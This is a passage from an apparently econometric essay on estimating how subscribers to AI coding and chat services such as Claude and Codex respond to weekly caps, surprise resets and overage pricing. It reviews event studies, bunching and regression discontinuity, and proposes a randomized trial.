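Nevo and colleagues compared each person with their own average, which accounts for differences between people but not for one person's busy and quiet weeks. They also assumed that each day's demand is independent of the last, and they found no major problem with this when they checked it for broadband. The assumption is riskier for AI, because a coding project can keep someone busy for days. A better approach is to find changes in the allowance, or in its expiry date, that the user's own workload did not cause.

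### Days to the reset

An event study lines up records by their distance from an event, which here is the reset. The regression is

use = user's usual level + date effect + Σ *b*ₙ × (1 if the reset is *n* days away, otherwise 0) + chance.

The date effect captures anything that changes everyone's use on a given date, such as a holiday. If the analyst leaves out a day in the middle of the week as the baseline, *b*₁ is the extra use on the last day before the reset.

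A Claude account resets at the same time every week. For someone whose reset falls on Thursday night, every Thursday is the last day, so that person's records can't separate a rush from a habit of working hard on Thursdays. The analyst needs users with different reset days. These invented averages show how the comparison works:

| Average use | Reset on Monday night | Reset on Thursday night |
|---|---|---|
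| Mondays | 10 | 9 |
| Thursdays | 11 | 13 |

The Thursday group uses 4 more units on Thursdays than on Mondays, and the Monday group uses 1 more unit on Thursdays than on Mondays. If *w* is the ordinary difference between the two weekdays and *r* is the last-day rush, then *w* + *r* = 4 and *w* − *r* = 1. Use is therefore ordinarily 2.5 units higher on Thursdays, and the last-day rush adds 1.5 units.

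This works only if the two groups would otherwise have the same weekly pattern of use. Anthropic assigns the reset day regardless of when a person starts, so users can't pick a convenient one, but it does not say that the assignment is random. If European accounts mostly reset on Thursdays and American ones on Mondays, the calculation would include differences between the regions. One check is to group older accounts by reset day and compare their use before August 2025, when Claude had no weekly limit. The groups should have had the same weekly pattern then.

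Codex's reset day moves because each new week starts with the user's first request after the old allowance expires. The same person can therefore have a Tuesday reset one month and a Friday reset the next. But this also means the first day of each new week always contains some use, which would look like a jump after the reset. Counting from the moment the old allowance expired avoids this.

The average can also hide a response, because users with allowance to spare may rush to use it on the last day while others have already run out. Analysts should study these groups separately, sorting users by how often they had allowance left in earlier weeks. Sorting them by what is left this week would bring back the busy-week problem.

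Even a perfect event study of weekly resets can't separate shifted use from added use. Someone who normally uses 10 units a day might move 1 unit from each of the other six days to the last day, using 16 units on the last day and 9 on each of the others. Someone else might add 7 units on the last day, using 17 units then and 10 on each of the others. The gap between the last day and the other days is 7 units in both cases, and the regression treats the difference in totals as a difference in the users' usual levels.

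### Surprise resets

An unscheduled reset interrupts the weekly cycle and changes the shadow price by a different amount for each user. The table shows how a forward-looking user in the seven-day example would respond to a refill that arrives overnight and starts a new week.

| Position that evening | Next day's use without the refill | Next day's use with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units left, 5 days to go | 4 | 10 |
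| 40 units left, 4 days to go | 10 | 10 |
| 60 units left, 4 days to go | 12 | 10 |
| Reset due that night anyway | 10 | 10 |

The spot price is zero in every row, with or without the refill, so a myopic user would not respond to the refill. A rise in use among people in the first row would therefore be evidence of foresight. The joining-date study of health plans used the same logic, since the future price varied there while the spot price did not. People who have already run out need a separate analysis, because their use would jump after a refill even if they never planned ahead.

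Woolf points out that a surprise reset can arrive hours before the scheduled one and bring no benefit. Users in that position are close to an ideal comparison group because they see the same announcement and try the same new model as everyone else, but would have had a full allowance within hours anyway.

A simple regression is

change in daily use = *a* + *c* × change predicted by the table + chance.

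The number *a* measures whatever changed for everyone that day. If *c* is 1, people respond as predicted in the table, and if *c* is 0, they ignore the shadow price.

The busy-week problem remains, because someone with 20 units left and five days to go used 50 units in two days and would probably have slowed down or finished the job soon anyway. Comparing these users with people in the same position in weeks without a surprise refill corrects for this. If users with 20 units left use 3 units more on the day after the refill than on the day before, while similar users in ordinary weeks use 1 unit less, the difference is 4 units. If the comparison group also used 1 unit more than it would in an ordinary week, perhaps to try a new model, the refill accounts for 3 of the 4 units.

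OpenAI does not choose its reset dates at random. The announcements collected by Codex Resets include one that followed three faults in 24 hours and another that marked the launch of the $100 plan. After an outage, people catch up on delayed work, so their use would rise even without a refill. Milestone resets are also a problem because OpenAI celebrated 7, 8 and 9 million active users within days of releasing GPT-5.6, when its traffic was growing faster than ever. The reset for Codex's first anniversary and one meant "to celebrate a good week" are better suited to measuring the response. Analysts also have to leave out resets that users could see coming, such as the second reset that a July post promised for later the same day.

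The date effect removes a launch's influence only if the launch affects everyone equally. Heavy users are probably the most eager to try a new model, and they also tend to have the least allowance left. Launches without a reset would show how much this matters.

Refills don't reach every account at once, which allows another comparison. OpenAI said in its posts that various refills would take between 30 minutes and a few hours to reach everyone. If the order is unrelated to how much people use, analysts can compare accounts that already have the refill with accounts still waiting for it on the same afternoon. But the comparison lasts only an hour or two, and many people won't notice a refill that quickly.

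Banked resets need a different comparison because users apply them when they are busy, and their use would be high then even without the reset. Analysts should compare people who received a banked reset with people who did not, whether or not the recipients ever applied it. OpenAI selects the recipients of each offer and may deliver it to them at different times, so a comparison group often exists. On 12 July, 500,000 users received a banked reset a day before everyone else did. These early recipients were probably not a random sample, because the announcement also mentioned a fault that had affected some people who had applied a banked reset. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* now mentions similar "limit resets" that subscribers can apply themselves.

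Paid resets are even harder to study, because buyers choose both whether to pay and when. OpenAI offers them only to some accounts, depending partly on the plan and the billing country. Comparing all users in a country before and after the offer arrives there would be safer than comparing buyers with non-buyers.

An outside researcher could not do most of this with records that users donate. The reset history OpenAI shows users covers only 30 days of banked resets and omits general and paid resets.

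### Limits that change for only some products or plans

When a provider changes a limit for one group, the usual method is difference-in-differences:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before).

It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new limit.

Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limit in May 2026 and left the limits on its other products unchanged. Using Claude's ordinary chat as the comparison can overstate the response, because the same people use both. Suppose a subscriber's weekly use of Claude Code rises from 50 to 60 units, while chat falls from 20 to 15 because the subscriber has moved some work to Claude Code. Subtracting the change in chat from the change in Claude Code gives an effect of 10 − (−5) = 15 units, although total use rose by only 5.

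Comparing people instead of products avoids this error. Older Enterprise accounts that pay per seat got the higher limit, and Enterprise accounts that pay by use did not. Employees in both groups probably do similar work. Companies that pay by use may still have been growing at a different rate, which researchers could check in records from before May. But Anthropic also doubled the five-hour limit on 6 May, a week before the weekly limit rose. Only those seven days of earlier records have the same five-hour limit as the later ones, and heavy users had hardly any time to adjust to it.

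The 2025 holiday promotion is less useful. Anthropic (2025) doubled both the five-hour and the weekly limits for individual Pro and Max subscribers from 25 to 31 December, but not for Team or Enterprise users. Office workers take that week off, while people with hobby projects may have more time than usual, so usage in the two groups would have diverged even without the promotion. Anthropic also reset everyone's weekly cap at the start of the promotion, so any change in usage mixes the effect of the refill with that of the higher limits.

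OpenAI's return to a five-hour limit on 25 August gives a cleaner test of the short window because it covered Plus and standard Business accounts, while Pro accounts have only a weekly limit. Analysts can compare how Plus and Pro subscribers' use changed after that date. If Plus subscribers spread the same weekly total over more hours relative to Pro subscribers, the limit changed only their timing. A relative fall in their weekly total would mean that some work moved elsewhere or never happened. Pro subscribers tend to be heavier users, so analysts should match them to Plus subscribers who had similar habits earlier in the summer.

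OpenAI recently corrected its count of GPT-6.2 use, began to widen the shared allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, and reset all paid accounts, all within about two weeks. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. But according to Gupta, the correction applied only to some requests to two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, so an analyst could compare people who relied on those models before the correction with people who mostly used others. Sorting people by their use after the correction would be a mistake, because some will have switched models when they began to hit their limits sooner.

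Instant chat, which OpenAI exempts from the shared allowance, is also a poor comparison group, because subscribers who want to save allowance can move their questions there. An analyst would want to measure that shift as part of the response.

### Use before an announced change

With an announced change, the outcome is what people do before the date. For the September change to Claude Code's weekly limit, which Saini reported 16 days ahead, a rush would appear in the records for those 16 days. The share of it that users moved from later is

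shortfall after the change ÷ rise before it.

If people use 12 more units before the date than they otherwise would have, and 9 fewer after it, then three-quarters of the increase is use they moved forward from after the date.

The September change makes the shortfall hard to measure, because a lower limit reduces use even if nobody shifts their use earlier. To separate that reduction from the effect of shifting, we would need to know how people would have behaved under the new limit without warning. Use may also have changed because many people return from holiday in early September, and because some users may have expected another extension after the earlier ones.

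An announced reset is easier to study, because everyone has a full allowance afterwards. Faisal reported the 2 December reset the day before it happened. A subscriber whose allowance was due to expire at 6 p.m. that day, two hours after the reset, lost only two hours in which to use it. A subscriber whose allowance was due to expire on 6 December lost four days, and so had much more reason to hurry. The first subscriber may already have been rushing to meet the original deadline, so the analyst should compare each subscriber with people at the same point in their week on 24 and 25 November.

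OpenAI announced this reset on X, where many subscribers would not have seen it. If one in five subscribers knew about it and each of them used 5 extra units, average use would rise by only 1 unit. OpenAI needs that average to plan capacity, but it would greatly understate how strongly informed users respond.

### People who join partway through a period

Claude's assigned reset days may also allow a weekly version of the joining-date study. Two people subscribe on a Monday morning to a plan with 42 units a week, and each would ideally use 12 units a day. The first person's allowance resets on Wednesday night, which leaves 14 units a day. The second person's resets on Sunday night, which leaves 6 a day. If both look ahead, the first uses 12 units on Monday and the second uses 6. If both are myopic, they each use 12. A short first period therefore encourages use under an allowance, the opposite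 of its effect under a deductible.

The design depends on new subscribers getting a full allowance for a shortened first week. Anthropic says users get the full allowance "each cycle", which suggests that this includes the shortened week. If Anthropic instead reduced the first allowance in proportion to the week's length, everyone would have the same amount per day and there would be no difference in allowances to compare.

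New subscribers are also unusual. Some have just subscribed for a large job, and many won't yet know when their allowance resets. Even if they failed to plan their use in the first week, experienced users might plan theirs well.

If a provider sold a plan whose monthly allowance reset on the first for everyone, and gave late joiners the full amount, users' first periods would last anywhere from one to 31 days. But people who join on the 3rd may differ from those who join on the 28th, perhaps because of when they are paid or when their projects start. Because Claude assigns users their reset days, the analyst can compare people who joined on the same day but have first periods of different lengths.

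### Bunching where paid overage begins

When users can pay to continue past the cap, a different method can estimate their response from the number who stop exactly at the cap. Saez (2010) developed this method in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* for income tax, where the rate on the next dollar jumps at certain incomes. The more strongly people respond to the rate, the more of them should end the year at one of those incomes. In American tax records, Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of a tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed, who can more easily adjust the income they report.

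In the 70-unit week with overage at $1, everyone whose ideal use is between 70 and 77 units stops at 70. If there are 40 users for each unit of ideal use in that range, 280 people bunch at the cap. An analyst who sees the 280 can work backwards:

response per dollar = extra users at the cap ÷ (users per unit × overage price).

In this example, the response is 280 ÷ (40 × 1), or 7 units a week for each dollar increase in price. The tax version uses percentages, but a percentage increase from a price of zero is undefined, so the AI version uses units.

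Few people stop at precisely 70 units, because a long agent task may take them past it. Kleven (2016) describes the usual solution in the review *Bunching*. The analyst leaves out a band around the kink, fits a smooth curve to the number of users on either side, and counts any users in the band above the curve as extra.

Blomquist, Newey, Kumar and Liang (2021) object in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that this curve is a guess. Everyone who wanted between 70 and 77 units appears at 70, so we can't tell from the records how many people wanted each amount. The same 280 people would imply a response of 14 units per dollar if there were 20 users per unit, and 3.5 if there were 80. The paper proves that a single set of totals can fit any positive elasticity unless the analyst restricts the shape of the underlying demand.

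Modest restrictions still narrow the range of possible responses. If there are 40 users per unit just below the cap and 30 just above it, and the number falls steadily in between, the response must be between 7 and 9.3 units per dollar. Observing the same population under several overage prices can narrow the range further, but only with assumptions about how demand depends on price.

This method can't work with a hard cap. If the cap is 70 units, everyone who wants 70 or more stops at 70, however sensitive they are to price.

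On Claude, only subscribers who have switched on usage credits face a price after the cap. They can switch credits off at any time, so a spike in the number of subscribers at the cap may include people who had just done so and faced a hard cap instead. Credits start when a subscriber exhausts either the five-hour or the weekly allowance, so someone can start paying with most of the week's allowance left. The kink therefore falls at different weekly totals for different subscribers.

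OpenAI's paid resets create what economists call a notch, because the bill jumps at the cap instead of rising more steeply beyond it. Few users would buy a whole new allowance to ask one more question, so few should end the week just above the cap. A gap in that range would show that users weigh the price, but a purchase also restarts the week, so an analyst would first have to decide which week the extra use belongs to.

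A more basic limitation is that bunching uses only the total at the end of the period, so it can't show when people used their units. Two people who both stop at 70 units may have used them in opposite orders, like Ana and Ben in the earlier example.

### Gomes's predictions and the cap as a dividing line

Gomes makes four predictions that analysts can test on usage records. The first is that use will rise after a reset because people don't want to waste what they have paid for, much as they spend expiring balances in flexible spending accounts. But that spending rises before the deadline. A rise after an AI reset would more likely come from postponed work or from people who no longer need to save their allowance.

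Gomes also expects heavy users to respond less to price than light users. In the broadband study, however, most high-volume households were highly sensitive to price. Testing this on AI subscribers would require variation in price, but light users who stay under the cap never pay for an extra request.

The third prediction is that Anthropic's weekly limits reduced use among the heaviest users after August 2025. This is close to certain, because a hard cap stops anyone who would have gone past it, but the size of the reduction is an open question. Gomes recognizes that simply comparing users above and below the new limit would be misleading, because the two groups already differed. People who had an unusually busy July would also have used less in September without any limit.

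Gomes suggests a synthetic control as one remedy. This is a weighted mix of unaffected users whose earlier use followed the same path as the affected group's. It may be hard to build, because nearly everyone with very heavy use was subject to the new limits. Customers who pay by the token could be used in the mix, but they have always had a reason to economize.

The other remedy is a regression discontinuity at the cap. This method compares people just on either side of a threshold, such as students who barely passed and barely failed an exam. It assumes that people can't precisely control which side they end up on, but an AI user watching a usage meter can. A careful user may stop at 98 percent, and someone afraid of wasting allowance may keep going to 100. A hard cap also leaves nobody beyond the threshold to compare. OpenAI lets users apply a banked reset only when they have less than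 80 percent of an allowance left. Users can control which side of that threshold they are on too, since someone with 81 percent left can ask a few more questions to qualify.

An analyst could instead sort people by their use before Anthropic announced the limits, when nobody had a reason to aim for a particular total. That would solve the control problem, but the effect would not jump at the limit, because it starts at zero there and grows with prior use. With a limit of 70 units, people who had used 69, 71 and 80 units a week would lose 0, 1 and 10 units. The analyst would therefore need a regression kink design, which estimates a change in slope. Because most people's use varies from week to week, even the slope would change gradually, and the analyst would need a very large sample to detect it.

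The last prediction is that subscribers on expensive plans will use more than their personal characteristics would suggest, because heavy users choose large plans. They probably will, but a large plan also leads the same person to use more, since it allows more use at no extra charge. Comparing people's use before they upgrade would isolate the choice of plan, while giving some subscribers a larger plan at random would isolate the effect of the allowance.

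### Modeling thousands of kinds of user

Natural experiments show how people responded to changes that have already happened. A provider that wants to predict the effect of replacing the weekly limit with a monthly one needs a model of how users decide. Estimating such a model is called structural estimation, and Nevo and colleagues used it for broadband.

The researchers described each type of household with five numbers: how quickly the value of extra data declines, how much the household values its time, how much it cares about speed, and the average and spread of its daily demand. With seven values for each number, there were 7⁵ = 16,807 types. For every type and plan, they used the backward method described earlier to find the best amount of data to use each day. They assumed each type had chosen the plan that suited it best.

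The next step was to find how common each type was. The researchers chose weights that made the model's predictions match the records, roughly by minimizing

Σ over situations of (figure in the data − Σ over types of weight × type's prediction)².

A situation is a day of the cycle combined with a level of past use, and the figures are the average use and the share of households in that situation. Each plan's weights must be nonnegative and add up to one. For example, suppose two types are equally likely to reach day 25 with 90 percent of the allowance used, and one then uses 1 GB a day and the other 3 GB. If average recorded use is 1.8 GB a day, the first type has a weight of 60 percent and the second 40 percent.

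Only 53 of the 16,807 types received a weight above 0.01 percent, and the 20 most common accounted for 90 percent of households. Allowing more values for each number added no types above that weight.

The model avoids the busy-week problem by assuming that each day's demand is independent. Under that assumption, a household that has used most of its allowance is no more likely than usual to want a lot tomorrow, so any slowdown must be a response to the shadow price. The broadband data also included households with unlimited plans, which showed what people use when data is free. The provider regularly texted and emailed customers who had used over half of their allowance, so they probably knew how much they had used.

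A model of AI subscribers would have to include projects that last several days, work that people can postpone, the choice of model and two overlapping limits. Each addition multiplies the calculations. With 100 levels of weekly allowance and seven days, there are 700 situations to solve for each type of subscriber. Adding 20 levels of the five-hour allowance and 20 sizes of backlog makes 280,000. The model would also need users' beliefs about surprise resets, which do not appear in any log.

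### A randomized trial

A provider could avoid most of these problems by randomizing what each subscriber gets. OpenAI already gives away resets, so it could run a trial by changing little more than how it hands them out. The trial would randomly divide subscribers on a weekly plan who have at least eight weeks of past records into four groups.

| Group | Extra allowance | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None until the trial ends | None |
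| Surprise | A full refill at a random time | None |
| Notice | The same refill | A message in the app 48 hours before |
| Banked | One reset to apply within 30 days | A message when it arrives |

Unlike OpenAI's current refills, the trial's refill would not move the next scheduled reset, so the trial would measure the value of extra allowance separately from the drawback of a delayed reset. The control group would also be assigned random refill times but would receive no refill, so that the other groups' use could be compared with theirs around matching dates.

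Comparing the surprise group with the control group after the refill would show how people respond to a lower shadow price. The clearest evidence would come from users who still had allowance left when the refill came, because their spot price was zero before and after it.

The notice and surprise groups would have the same allowance from the refill onwards. They would differ only in what they knew during the previous 48 hours, so any later difference in use must come from what people did in that time. The results might look like this, in units per person:

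| Period | Notice group minus surprise group |
|---|---|
| 48 hours before the refill | +6.0 |
| First three days after | −2.5 |
| Rest of the first two weeks | −1.5 |
| Third and fourth weeks | 0.0 |
| **Total** | **+2.0** |

In this invented case, notice led people to use 6 more units before the refill. They moved 4 of those units from later, and the other 2 were additional use. The analyst should keep following both groups until the gap between their running totals stops changing, because people may have moved some of the work from weeks later.

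Subscribers who always use their full allowance need an extra measure. If they do 4 units of next week's work early, they will use the freed allowance for other tasks next week, so their use won't fall. Their total use has risen by 4 units, but the tasks they did early were shifted. The trial should therefore record refused requests, credit purchases and a coded label for the project behind each long job. A project that moves ahead of the refill, followed by fewer refused requests the next week, would suggest shifted work.

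Some people will have no allowance left when the message arrives, so they can't rush to use it up, but they may put off buying credits. In both groups, the analyst should identify these people by their remaining allowance just before the message was due, because the message changes how much people have left afterwards.

For the banked group, the main outcomes are when people apply the reset and how much allowance they have left when they do. Giving half the group 10 days to apply it and the other half 30 would show whether a deadline causes a rush. If it does, use should rise around day 10 in one half and day 30 in the other.

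A smaller trial could move some accounts' reset day at random, with a full allowance after each move, to compare the same person's use on Thursdays at different distances from the reset. Another could randomly assign people 60, 70 or 80 units a week to test whether a cap restrains those who never reach it. If subscribers who rarely used more than 50 units a week before the trial use more with 80 than with 60, they were probably holding back in case of a busy day.

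Users talk to each other, so the provider should assign everyone in a company to the same group and avoid announcing anything on X. It would also have to stop giving general resets for the month. OpenAI gave six in nine days in July, which would have refilled every group's allowance and erased most of the differences between the groups.

The trial would need many people, because differences in use between people are much larger than the effects. If the standard deviation of monthly use is 120 units, each group needs about 56,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2 units at the usual 5 percent significance level. If past use explains three-quarters of the variation between people, adjusting for it reduces this to about 14,000 per group. For comparison, Codex and ChatGPT Work had 9 million active users in July.
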